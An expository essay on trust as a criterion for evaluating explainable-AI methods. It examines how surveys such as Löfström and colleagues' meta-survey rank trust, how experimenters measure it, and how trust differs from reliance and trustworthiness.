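# Trust as an evaluation criterion for explainable AI: why surveys rank it first and why it is hard to measure

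## Explanations, evaluation criteria and how trust became a goal

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs or workings of AI models understandable to people. It is needed because some models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, compute an output in so many numerical steps that even their builders cannot see from those steps why the model gave one answer and not another. Researchers have produced many methods for explaining these opaque models, so they now also need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. One common criterion is trust. By this criterion, an explanation succeeds if the person who receives it comes to trust the system, or to trust it to the right degree.

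### What a post-hoc explanation is

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, gives the example of a doctor whose software reads a patient's record and predicts flu. The explanation shows her that sneezing and headache counted towards flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. She can then use her medical knowledge to judge whether those are sensible grounds, which she couldn't do with the prediction alone. She would notice at once if the top item were the patient's identification number. This is a real hazard. In one dataset the paper cites, the patient number correlated strongly with the outcome that the model had to predict.

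An explanation of this kind is post-hoc, meaning "after the fact", because a separate method produces it once the model has given its output. LIME does so by experiment. It switches items of the record off at random, many times over, runs the opaque model on each altered record and notes how the output changes. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the altered records that lie closest to the original. In symbols, the explanation ξ of a record x is

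ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the opaque model and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. πₓ measures how close an altered record is to x, L measures how poorly g approximates f near x, and Ω is the complexity of g. The doctor sees the weights of the selected g. The method doesn't need access to the internal workings of f, so it works on any classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories).

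An inherently interpretable model needs no second model to explain it. If the software were a decision tree with five questions about symptoms, the doctor could follow the branches to the diagnosis. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) treats interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as something a method actively does for a user. It adds that many authors do not distinguish between the two terms.

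A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". An explanation that can only highlight patches of the image cannot show that the model based its label on the colour of the whole image. A weighted sum that approximates the model well near one patient's data may also approximate it badly near another's.

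### Criterion, measure and threshold

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects the model. It is a criterion, meaning a quality by which people judge explanations. A measure is a procedure that turns a criterion into a number. Ribeiro and colleagues measured fidelity by training classifiers simple enough to read directly, each using at most ten features for any one prediction, and calculating what share of those features the explanations recovered. On two sets of product reviews, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent. A threshold is the score at which an explanation counts as good enough, and the experiment does not establish whether 90 per cent would be enough for a hospital.

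Most of this literature sets no threshold for an acceptable score. Löfström and colleagues looked for thresholds in their meta-survey (a review of other reviews) and found none for any criterion. Researchers can therefore show that one method scores higher than another without knowing whether either is acceptable. In *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Speith and Langer (2023) make the same complaint about model size, a popular proxy for understandability. They note that no standard exists for how small a model must be, and that some large models are easier to follow than smaller ones.

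Calling trust hard to measure can mean that researchers disagree about what trust is, that the questionnaires are poor, or that nobody knows what score to aim for. Better questionnaires would fix only the second problem.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations by who takes part and what they do. Most authors who classify such evaluations start from this scheme.

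Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For the flu software, doctors would diagnose patients with its help, and the experimenters would measure whether the explanations led to better diagnoses or more errors caught. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) adds that the doctors' results need a reasonable baseline for comparison. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding one, which is how well explanations written by people help others do the same task. They regard success in such an experiment as strong evidence because it directly tests the system's purpose. These experiments are slow and expensive, and according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), researchers who study language models seldom attempt them.

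Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks, so that members of the public can stand in for specialists. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, use an input and an explanation to predict the model's output, right or wrong, or work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar experiment with workers recruited online, who had no expertise in machine learning. The workers saw explanations from two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. One classifier scored higher on the standard test, at 94.0 per cent against 88.6, but lower on new web pages, at 57.3 per cent against 69.0. Most workers correctly chose the other classifier.

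Functionally-grounded evaluation measures the quality of an explanation with a formal proxy, such as the number of features it mentions or the depth of a decision tree, and involves no human participants. It is the cheapest option and suits immature methods, but the proxy is only as good as the earlier human studies that validated it. Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open which proxies predict success on which real tasks. They propose finding out by filling in a large table of methods against tasks, but concede that each cell would need its own costly experiment.

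Trust is hard to assess at the last of these levels because it is an attitude, and a formal proxy has no attitudes. Ribeiro and colleagues nevertheless tried to simulate it. They marked a quarter of a classifier's features as untrustworthy and simulated a user who rejected any prediction whose explanation suggested that it depended on those features. They then checked the rejections against the classifier's actual behaviour. LIME outperformed the rival methods, which is evidence that its explanations contain the information a perfectly attentive reader would need, though a real reader, such as a tired doctor, may respond to them quite differently.

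### Model, explanation and user

Criteria also differ in what they evaluate. Löfström and colleagues divide them into criteria for the model, the explanation and the user. For the flu software, the model criteria include how often the diagnosis is right, whether the error rate is worse for some groups of patients and whether the system protects private records. The explanation criteria include fidelity and the requirement that two identical patients receive identical explanations. The user criteria include the doctor's satisfaction and her trust. All three kinds are necessary because an explanation can be flawless even when the model is bad, and a doctor can be delighted with an explanation that misdescribes the software.

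Speith and Langer arrange similar material as a chain of causes. An explanation method supplies information, the information helps a person understand the system, and understanding serves some further goal, such as trust, acceptance or the joint performance of person and machine. Measuring trust is appealing because trust is at the end of this chain, among the things people want from explanations. But measuring trust is not enough to determine how it came about. Speith and Langer warn that an explanation may raise trust merely by making an output look justified, without improving the person's understanding.

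### How trust became attached to explanation

In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should measure the usefulness of explanations instead of trust, and give a short history of how explanation became linked to trust. They begin with recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. In 2000 Herlocker and colleagues described these systems as black boxes and tested which explanations made consumers more willing to accept a recommendation. Some explanations made them less willing. Bilgic and Mooney wrote in 2005 that users must trust a system's recommendations to benefit from them, and a year later Pu and Chen studied interfaces designed to inspire trust. Davis and colleagues interpret all this work as an effort to get a sceptical public to adopt systems that their builders already understood.

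Later documents support much of this account. Ribeiro and colleagues cite research on film recommendations that found explanations increase acceptance, and they start from the premise that people will not use a model they do not trust. But Bilgic and Mooney, who also studied recommender systems, argued that helping users judge an item correctly matters more in the long run than persuading them to take it.

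Davis and colleagues are less reliable on LIME itself. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it for any classifier, did much of their testing on text, and had ordinary users in mind from the start. Davis and colleagues describe it as a method for image classifiers and group it with the tools that researchers used to look inside their own neural networks after such networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use.

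Explanations can also succeed by lowering trust, as an experiment in "Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" showed. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 out of 27 said they trusted it to work in the real world. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 still trusted it, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

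The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the United States military, made the same idea an aim of a large programme. Its call for proposals of 10 August 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked for systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". The intended user was someone like an intelligence analyst, who must decide which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue. The call cited LIME as one promising approach. It also dated the origins of explanation to well before recommender systems, in work from 1975 onwards on programs that reasoned in logical steps and could print those steps.

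Davis and colleagues credit this announcement with bringing the phrase "appropriate trust" into common use among researchers. The announcement did make the idea an official goal, worded as "appropriately trust", but how far the phrase spread because of DARPA is harder to establish. Some descriptions of the programme also left out "appropriately". Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA artificial intelligence project aims to help humans and machines get along* described an aim to "understand, trust, and manage" AI. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) reported that people would not make full use of AI until they trusted it not to fail. Even *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), which looked back as the programme closed, referred in its abstract to helping users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI.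 The omission changes what counts as success, and the wolf experiment would count as a failure under the shorter wording.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists appropriate trust as one of four things for the programme's experiments to measure, alongside the user's satisfaction, the user's mental model (the picture a person has of how the system works) and performance on the task. The experiments were to compare people who worked with explanations, with partial explanations and with none. DARPA had already acknowledged in its call that measuring the effectiveness of explanations was "a research challenge in its own right". The call also sketched three levels of evaluation: automated checks, tests with online workers, and intensive studies of people doing complex tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim published their own three levels some months later.

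Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves link trust and explanation more loosely, treating trust as one of several goals, along with fairness, privacy and reliability, that explanations can help people check. They also observe that some systems need no explanation because long study and use in real applications have already given people grounds to trust them.

### The argument in four steps

By the time Löfström and colleagues reviewed the surveys, trust had become a standard entry in lists of evaluation criteria. Their own interest was in comparing explanation methods with one another, which is difficult if every researcher picks a different criterion and decides alone what score will do. Their summary of what the surveys hold about trust contains a compact argument:

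1. Trust is one of the most important criteria for the success of an explanation.
2. Trust is subjective.
3. Because it is subjective, trust is hard to measure.
4. Evaluations must therefore also measure outcomes, meaning what the person and the machine achieve together.

The "therefore" in the last line joins two points that Löfström and colleagues make separately. They do infer that trust is hard to measure from the fact that it is subjective. But they want outcome measures because a user may trust a system, and like its explanations, and still fail to notice when it is wrong. That reason would hold even if a questionnaire could measure trust perfectly, so the call for outcome measures doesn't depend on the claim that subjective things are hard to measure. The word "also" does mean, however, that supporters of the call would have to keep some measure of attitude.

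## How the surveys rank trust

Löfström and colleagues call trust "one of the absolute most important criteria for success", a view they attribute to several of the surveys they reviewed. The difficulty of measuring trust would matter less if trust were a minor criterion.

Calling trust the "most important" criterion can mean at least four things: researchers give it as their reason for explaining a model, more surveys include it than any other criterion, experimenters measure it most often, or people rate it above other qualities when asked what they want from an explanation. A criterion can come first in one of these rankings and low in another, so each needs its own evidence.

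### From 250 articles to fifteen surveys

Löfström and colleagues call their review semi-systematic. They followed a documented search procedure but kept it broad, because several disciplines study explanations under different names. They searched Scopus, Google Scholar and Web of Science for work in computer science, social science, business and marketing, and decision science, and added some widely cited preprints.

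A search for the keyword "explanation method" returned 138 articles and one for "trust" returned 112, for a total of 250. After reading the abstracts, the researchers dropped 214 articles that did not study how to evaluate explanations. Of the remaining 36, nine were surveys. The researchers found three more surveys through the reference lists of those nine and another three through articles that cited the surveys. This makes fifteen, which matches the paper's table of included works, although one sentence in the paper gives the number as fourteen.

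Löfström and colleagues used "trust" as one of their two search keywords but had no keyword for fidelity, so surveys that discuss trust had an extra chance of being included. They chose the two keywords that were most frequent in a preliminary reading and presumed that these would exclude nothing relevant. They also tried "evaluation criteria", "evaluation", "metrics" and "taxonomy", which favour no particular criterion, but dropped them because they limited the number of results. They do not report how many of the nine surveys came from each keyword, so the size of the bias is unknown. The bias would tend to raise the share of surveys that include trust.

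The fifteen works also differ greatly in kind, though each counts once. The paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim, which mostly proposes how to run evaluations, counts as a survey. So does Gunning and Aha's description of the DARPA programme, which has thirty references. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review by Mueller and colleagues, has 739.

The fifteen surveys are also not independent of one another. Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller and Gary Klein co-wrote two of them. Löfström and colleagues calculate that the surveys could cover as many as 2,750 articles if their reference lists never overlapped, and as few as 739 if they overlapped completely, and expect the real number to lie in between. Where several surveys draw on the same earlier papers, their agreement about trust may reflect fewer separate judgements than there are surveys.

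### The count behind the ranking

The researchers extracted the criteria from each survey, along with their definitions and uses. They grouped criteria with similar definitions and gave each group the best-established name among them. They excluded criteria that had no description of how to quantify them, which left eleven groups. The table below shows how many of the fifteen surveys they cite for each group in their own table of criteria. It omits a few references in that table to works outside the fifteen.

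| Group | Other names in the group | What it concerns | Surveys out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | trust, calibrated trust, reliance | user | 11 |
| Performance | accuracy, certainty, confidence and others | model | 10 |
| Explanation satisfaction | comprehensibility, explanation goodness and others | user | 9 |
| Fairness | bias detection | model | 9 |
| Fidelity | faithfulness, description accuracy and others | explanation | 7 |
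| Privacy | none | model | 4 |
| Reliability | robustness | model | 4 |
| Identity | stability | explanation | 1 |
| Separability | consistency | explanation | 1 |
| Novelty | none | explanation | 1 |
| Representativeness | none | explanation | 1 |

Trust ranks first in Löfström and colleagues' table, with eleven of the fifteen surveys compared with ten for performance. This lead is uncertain, because in the text of the paper they cite one more survey for performance than in the table, which would make a tie. Their summary also fits a tie, since they name performance and appropriate trust together as the criteria that surveys refer to most often. The largest of the fifteen surveys, with 739 references, is not among the eleven they cite for trust.

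The result also depends on grouping trust with calibrated trust and reliance. Löfström and colleagues describe the group as the user's ability to distinguish correct predictions from erroneous ones and to act accordingly. Some of the surveys they include use the word "trust" differently. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe trusted systems as those that "have the confidence of human users", and give aircraft collision avoidance as an example. A pilot can have confidence in such a system without being able to tell when it is wrong. Löfström and colleagues acknowledge that grouping may have affected the counts. They give no separate figures for the terms they grouped, so it is unclear how many surveys are about confidence and how many are about good judgement.

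In their entry on plain trust, which they define as the degree to which the user agrees with the model, Löfström and colleagues claim that surveys rank trust first. They also warn there that complete trust in an imperfect model is hazardous, and they go on to recommend appropriate trust as an outcome that would let researchers compare explanation methods. Because the surveys' support is for the group of trust criteria as a whole, it cannot show whether plain trust or appropriate trust is ranked as important.

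Another difficulty is that the counts do not fully support the four criteria that the paper calls commonly accepted: performance, appropriate trust, fidelity and explanation satisfaction, which is how far users feel that they understand the system, its explanations and its interface. Löfström and colleagues say that each of the four appears in more than half of the surveys, but fidelity appears in only seven of fifteen. Fairness appears in nine, as many as explanation satisfaction, but is not one of the four. Löfström and colleagues may have counted only surveys that treat a criterion as necessary, which could explain why fairness is missing, but a stricter count could not have raised fidelity above seven.

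Replacing fidelity with fairness matters because the four criteria are supposed to cover the model, the explanation and the user, and only fidelity concerns the explanation. With fairness instead, the list would have two criteria for the model, two for the user and none for the explanation being evaluated.

Counting surveys also gives every mention the same weight. Eleven surveys that include trust anywhere in a list of seven goals produce the same total as eleven that put it first. The count is therefore good evidence that surveys commonly list trust as a goal, but weak evidence that they rank it above the others.

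### The five works cited for the claim

If the count cannot show that trust is more important than other criteria, that statement needs other support, but Löfström and colleagues give it no citation of its own. They cite five works in the same passage, after the statement that trust is subjective and therefore challenging to measure. A reader could easily take the five works as support for both statements.

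Doshi-Velez and Kim list trust last of seven goals that explanations can help people check, but the list is not in order of importance. They give more support to the claim that trust is hard to measure. They write that criteria such as safety and non-discrimination, unlike accuracy, often cannot be completely quantified, because nobody can list every test a system would need to pass or every factor that might cause it to discriminate. This problem of incomplete specification would arise even for a criterion that was not subjective. They also observe that research on fairness and privacy flourished once researchers had formalised those criteria, so they do not regard the difficulty as permanent in every case.

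Gunning and Aha list appropriate trust as one of four things for the DARPA programme to measure. This is evidence that a large funder thought it worth measuring, but the list gives all four equal standing.

*Machine Learning Interpretability* (2019), by Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso, is one of the eleven surveys that Löfström and colleagues count for trust, but their meta-survey uses it mainly for identity, separability, novelty and representativeness. It is their only source for these four of the eleven groups of criteria. Identity, for example, requires identical cases to receive identical explanations. None of the four depends on anyone's attitude, and Löfström and colleagues note that researchers can calculate them all without human participants.

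Hoff and Bashir's *Trust in Automation* (2015) deals with automated systems in general. It is neither one of the fifteen surveys nor one of the five articles that Löfström and colleagues single out because several surveys treated them as significant. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, quote Hoff and Bashir's view that trust plays a leading role in whether people are willing to rely on automated systems under uncertainty. That view concerns the causes of people's behaviour, and trust could be a major reason why people use a machine but still be a poor test of whether an explanation is good.

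The last of the five is *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* (2021), by Zhou and colleagues. According to Löfström and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues think a general computational benchmark for all explanation methods is unlikely because the characteristics involved are subjective. This supports a link between subjectivity and being hard to measure, but for explanations as a whole rather than for trust in particular. Löfström and colleagues cite the survey as evidence about trust, although it is one of the four that their table does not list as proposing trust as a criterion.

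The citations therefore add little to the ranking, which depends mainly on the count and on the general impression Löfström and colleagues formed from reading the surveys.

### Trust as a stated goal

The claim is better supported if "important" means that researchers give trust as a reason for their work. Visser and colleagues find that many studies in the field assume, openly or not, that explanations increase trust. They call this assumption the "explainability-trust hypothesis", a term from a 2021 paper by Kästner and colleagues. According to the introduction of *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), the usual reasoning in medicine is that explanations will give clinicians appropriate trust in an AI system and that hospitals will then be more likely to adopt it.

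Suresh and colleagues (2021) separate long-term goals, such as building trust, from immediate objectives, such as debugging a model or contesting one of its decisions, and from specific tasks. The more distant a goal is, the more factors other than the explanation affect whether anyone reaches it. Visser and colleagues list many such influences on trust, including the user's personality, mood and culture, the risk involved in the task, and the user's opinion of the institutions that develop or regulate the system. A doctor may therefore come to trust the flu software more for reasons unrelated to its explanations.

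The evidence that researchers reach this goal is mixed. Visser and colleagues collected 60 papers with experiments on user trust and recorded the results of 53. In 41 of these, the experimenters asked people about their trust. Self-reported trust rose in 23 and fell in three, and the other 15 found no effect or a mixed or inconclusive one. Some experimenters varied the model's accuracy instead of its explanations, and one group varied how human the system seemed.

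### What experimenters measure

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues provide the best evidence here on how often experimenters measure trust, at least in medicine. In May 2024 they searched five databases and found 13,860 records, more than a third of them duplicates. They kept 82 studies in which people assessed explanations from a working AI system. They excluded experiments in which a person secretly played the AI, and those whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical background doing a breast cancer task. In 75 of the 82, at least some participants had formal medical training.

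They then classified each measurement by what it measured, whatever the experimenters had called it. They defined trust as "perceived confidence in a system's competence". They report that 31 studies measured trust in their results section and 30 in their discussion, while their table of properties and their breakdown by type of study both come to 29. On any of these figures, more than a third of the studies measured trust.

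Understanding came first, with 33 studies, but the order again depends on how the properties are grouped. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues argue that understanding an explanation differs from understanding the model, since a doctor may read a chart correctly and still not know how the software works. Their table cites 18 studies for understanding the explanation and 24 for understanding the model, with 12 studies in both lists. If these count as separate properties, as they recommend, trust is the most frequently measured property, just ahead of usefulness with 27.

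Far fewer studies measured satisfaction, one of the four criteria that Löfström and colleagues call commonly accepted. Only eleven did, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that it matters less in healthcare than earlier frameworks suggested. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Löfström and colleagues define satisfaction as the feeling of understanding, which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues would classify under understanding. The rest of the disagreement depends on treating frequent measurement as a sign of importance, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' findings on reliance are a good reason not to do so. They call reliance an important aspect of the adoption of healthcare systems, yet report that only two of the 82 studies dealt with it. They explain that reliance develops through repeated use, while most of the studies tested a prototype once, and that nobody has settled who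 is responsible when a doctor follows a wrong recommendation.

Convenience may also help explain why studies measure trust so often. Twenty of the studies measured it with closed questions, such as a scale from "disagree" to "agree", which an experimenter can add to almost any session. Convenience cannot be the whole explanation, because efficiency is also easy to measure, mostly requiring just a clock, yet only twelve studies measured it.

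Fidelity barely appears in this ranking. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues call it correctness and cite one study that assessed it. Researchers can test fidelity on a computer without doctors, and a review limited to studies with users will miss most of that work, so the low count doesn't mean that medical researchers are indifferent to whether explanations are true. Such a review captures more of the work on trust, because only studies with users can measure it.

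Visser and colleagues reviewed 60 papers selected for studying trust, so their counts show what studies that claim to measure trust usually measure, but not whether experimenters measure trust more often than other criteria. Of the 53 papers with recorded results, 41 used self-report and 23 observed behaviour, such as how often people followed the system's advice. Eleven did both. Only 19 of the 60 papers also measured how well people performed the task, alone or together with the system. When trust ranks high among the criteria researchers measure, the data behind that ranking will therefore mostly be questionnaire answers.

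### What people rate highest

Surveys and experiments reflect researchers' priorities. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) takes a more direct approach. It compiles twelve criteria from the literature and reports how two groups rated the importance of each on a five-point scale from "not important" to "very important".

One group was 35 specialists in explainable AI, whom Liao and colleagues recruited by asking 25 well-published researchers to pass the survey on. Each specialist considered one of five applications: personal investment, loan approval, hiring, medical diagnosis, or predicting whether an offender will reoffend. Liao and colleagues selected the other group, 32 crowd workers, because they owned financial assets. These workers considered only the investment application, and most knew little about explainable AI. Before rating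 anything, they had to do a short exercise on each of the twelve criteria and get at least half of the exercises right.

Participants rated the criteria separately for six purposes an explanation might serve, including making a decision with the system's help, finding out what the system can and cannot do, and auditing it for legal compliance. The crowd workers skipped one purpose, improving the model, which is unfamiliar to most people.

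Both groups rated faithfulness, another name for fidelity, highest overall, with an average of 4.30 from the specialists and 4.38 from the crowd workers. Next came translucence and whether the explanation conveys how certain the system is. A translucent explanation states its limitations, such as the conditions under which it holds. The specialists rated novelty lowest, while the crowd workers rated compactness lowest.

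Trust was not among the twelve qualities that Liao and colleagues listed. They included only qualities of a good explanation and kept these separate from the results of using one, such as bugs found or decisions improved. Most of the twelve appear in two earlier works, one of which is the survey by Carvalho and colleagues that Löfström and colleagues cite in their passage on trust. Because trust was not rated, the ratings cannot show whether people would rank it above or below faithfulness. It is also unclear what that comparison would mean, because a person may want explanations to be faithful in order to know whether to trust the system.

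The ratings suggest that people want appropriate trust rather than trust alone, although this is an inference from ratings of things other than trust. Both groups gave high marks to information that would sometimes lower their confidence, such as a warning that the system is unsure. One specialist explained that knowing how certain a prediction is lets people take it "with 'a grain of salt'" when necessary.

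Liao and colleagues also found that the importance of a criterion depends on what the explanation is for. Completeness means that an explanation covers everything the system took into account. The specialists rated it 4.37 on average for auditing, where it came third, and 3.11 for help with a decision, where it came last. A doctor needs the reasons for one diagnosis, whereas an auditor needs all the factors the software uses. If the importance of trust varies as much, no single ranking can be right for every purpose.

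The two groups also disagreed sometimes. For finding out what a system can do, the crowd workers rated personalisation 4.28, tied for first with comprehensibility. They understood personalisation to mean explanations that suit the user's own needs and preferences. The specialists rated it 3.63, which placed it ninth. Researchers wrote all fifteen surveys in the meta-survey, and their priorities may differ from those of users in similar ways.

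These results need some caution because the samples were small and, as Liao and colleagues warn, opinions about imagined situations may not match what people would think or do with a real system. Even so, the ratings reveal a gap between what people consider important and what researchers study. When the purpose was decision support, the two groups together gave the communication of certainty the highest average rating of all, 4.31. Decision support was also the purpose in 50 of the 82 medical studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed. Only four of the 82 considered the model's certainty, and two of those did so because participants complained that it was missing.

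The same review offers a little evidence for trust as a criterion. In six of the studies, trust came up in interviews or similar material although the experimenters had not asked about it, so some clinicians and patients do think of trust unprompted when they talk about explanations. Six studies are too few to show how trust compares with their other concerns.

In 2025, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues described trust as "one of the most important properties of explanations" and cited five earlier works, including another meta-survey. Löfström and colleagues had written nearly the same sentence in 2022, also citing earlier reviews. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, however, had data on 82 studies that they could have used to test the claim.

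### Criteria that need no people

All these rankings come from user-focused research. Other researchers evaluate explanations by calculation. Nauta and colleagues reviewed this work in 2022, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues describe it as an extensive review of methods that involve no user studies. It covers properties of the explanation itself. According to Visser and colleagues, three of these concern presentation: how large the explanation is, how it organises information, and whether it includes accurate information about probability. Researchers can assess all three without knowing whether anyone trusts the explanation.

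Liao and colleagues likewise describe a large camp of researchers who evaluate explanations only by criteria such as faithfulness and stability. Löfström and colleagues instead concluded that the field concentrates on evaluations with people. The two descriptions are compatible because they draw on different kinds of papers. Löfström and colleagues read surveys about evaluation, and nearly half of the articles in their initial search came from the keyword "trust"; such work naturally focuses on people. Most of the papers that Liao and colleagues have in mind propose new algorithms, and their authors may promise trust in the introduction without testing for it.

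Few figures exist for how many papers test explanations with people, and some are out of date. Visser and colleagues report that Adadi and Berrada, whose review is one of the fifteen surveys, found in 2018 that only 5 per cent of the works on developing interpretable models considered evaluation at all. So at most 5 per cent tested with people. The 5 per cent figure predates most of the relevant experiments, since 80 of the 82 medical studies appeared in 2019 or later.

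In the medical review, which is more recent, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues screened titles and abstracts for signs that people had assessed an explanation, then discarded papers outside healthcare. They read the remaining 274 papers in full and found that 84 contained no evaluation with users. Because the screening favoured papers with user studies, the proportion without them is presumably higher in medical research on explainable AI as a whole.

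## What trust means and how it differs from reliance and trustworthiness

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues treated trust as a belief that a system is competent, while Löfström and colleagues treated it as the skill of telling right predictions from wrong ones and acting accordingly. A doctor can have either without the other. Other researchers use "trust" to mean willingness to take risks, agreement with a system's outputs, or use of the system.

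### Willingness and attitude

Much research on trust in AI starts from a definition that concerns people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which means having something to lose. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and is willing to depend on it whether or not she can monitor or control that party.

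Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from its causes. One cause is how trustworthy the other party seems, which depends on three perceived qualities: ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the truster) and integrity (following principles the truster accepts). Another is the truster's propensity to trust, which varies from person to person. Trustworthiness therefore doesn't guarantee trust, and some people trust when most others would see no reason to.

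They also distinguish trust from its results. A supervisor who trusts an employee takes a risk only when she acts on that trust, for example by handing over an important account. In their model, a person acts if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation. Two doctors who trust the flu software equally may therefore behave differently if one is treating a mild cough and the other a patient who could die.

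Trust also differs from predictability. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff do not trust him with bad news because they can predict how he will react. Similarly, an explanation could make software more predictable by revealing that it usually fails on elderly patients, and a doctor who treats such patients should then trust it less.

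This definition is hard to apply to software because Mayer and colleagues limit it to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. In their view, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Lee and See's 2004 definition, which comes from research on automation, is easier to apply. As quoted by Visser and colleagues, it defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Lee and See also include risk, but their definition is closer to an expectation about the system than to a willingness to depend on it.

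### Trust in a contract

A doctor might trust the flu software to diagnose adults and not to keep their records private. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, allow for this by defining trust in relation to a contract, meaning any behaviour that people expect of a system, whether or not anyone has written it down. Their definitions are as follows:

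- A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it is capable of doing so and accepts vulnerability to its actions.
- A person distrusts the system if she believes it is not capable of keeping the contract and therefore does not accept that vulnerability.

Each contract also applies to a particular context. A medical classifier may do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on patients with rarer features. Researchers who ask whether a doctor trusts the software therefore need to specify what she trusts it to do and for which patients.

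Contracts also clarify what it means to trust a model to be correct. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right in only half of its yes-or-no decisions, no better than chance. An explanation shows that it is right more often about some groups of applicants than about others. The model is no more accurate, but a loan officer can now judge better when to follow it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in correctness depends on whether users can see the patterns that separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, which is distinct from whether its overall accuracy is high.

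Trust is warranted, in their terms, if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, arranges the possibilities in a table:

| | The system can keep the contract | The system cannot keep the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The user trusts it | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| The user distrusts it | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

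The table is simpler than the definition because it leaves out what causes the trust. Jacovi and colleagues point out that good models often come with polished interfaces, because a large budget tends to pay for both. A user who trusts a system because of its polish would continue to trust it if the model got worse. By their definition, this trust is unwarranted even when the model is good, but the table would classify it as warranted. Miller does, however, state the causal condition beside the table, and concedes that the model of trust is simplified, since trust comes in degrees and changes with experience.

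Checking once whether a trusted system works therefore cannot show that the trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. A larger change in trust means that more of the original trust was warranted.

"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" (Jacovi et al., 2021) describes two ways warranted trust can arise. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how a system reasons and finding that the reasoning matches one's own idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence of how the system behaves, such as a long record of correct diagnoses. Explanations mainly serve intrinsic trust, so they are of limited help to people who can't judge the reasoning. A doctor knows that sneezing is a sensible reason to suspect flu, but a person with no medical knowledge could follow every branch of a small decision tree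 and still be unable to judge whether its questions were the right ones.

### Reliance and agreement

Reliance is something people do. Visser and colleagues describe it as a decision or action that takes an AI's recommendation into account. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives a narrower example, in which a physician relies on a medical AI by delegating prediction to it and accepting the result.

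Philosophers use the word differently. In 1986 Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the possibility of betrayal. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022) explains that people whose trust is violated may feel betrayed, whereas people who merely relied on someone can be disappointed but have no grounds to feel betrayed. In this sense, a person relies on a stool to hold her weight but does not trust it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people can do more than rely on AI, because they tend to attribute intentions to it. On this view, trust depends on how the user thinks of the machine, so a doctor who regards the flu software as a sophisticated thermometer would only be relying on it, however much she stood to lose. Lee and See's definition does not require the user to attribute intentions to the machine, and research on automation generally treats reliance as behaviour.

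Löfström and colleagues use two definitions of trust. In their entry on plain trust, they give its "literal meaning" as agreement with the model, so a user with complete trust accepts every prediction, right or wrong. In their entry on appropriate trust, they write that trust may also be an attitude that people form from information about the model and from past experience. This attitude leads to an intention to rely on the model or not, and the intention leads to behaviour.

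Trust is easy to measure if it means agreement. If a doctor accepts 80 of the software's 100 predictions, her trust is 80 per cent, and nothing about that figure is subjective. Yet Löfström and colleagues, in the same entry that defines trust as agreement, call it subjective and therefore challenging to measure, which fits only trust as an attitude.

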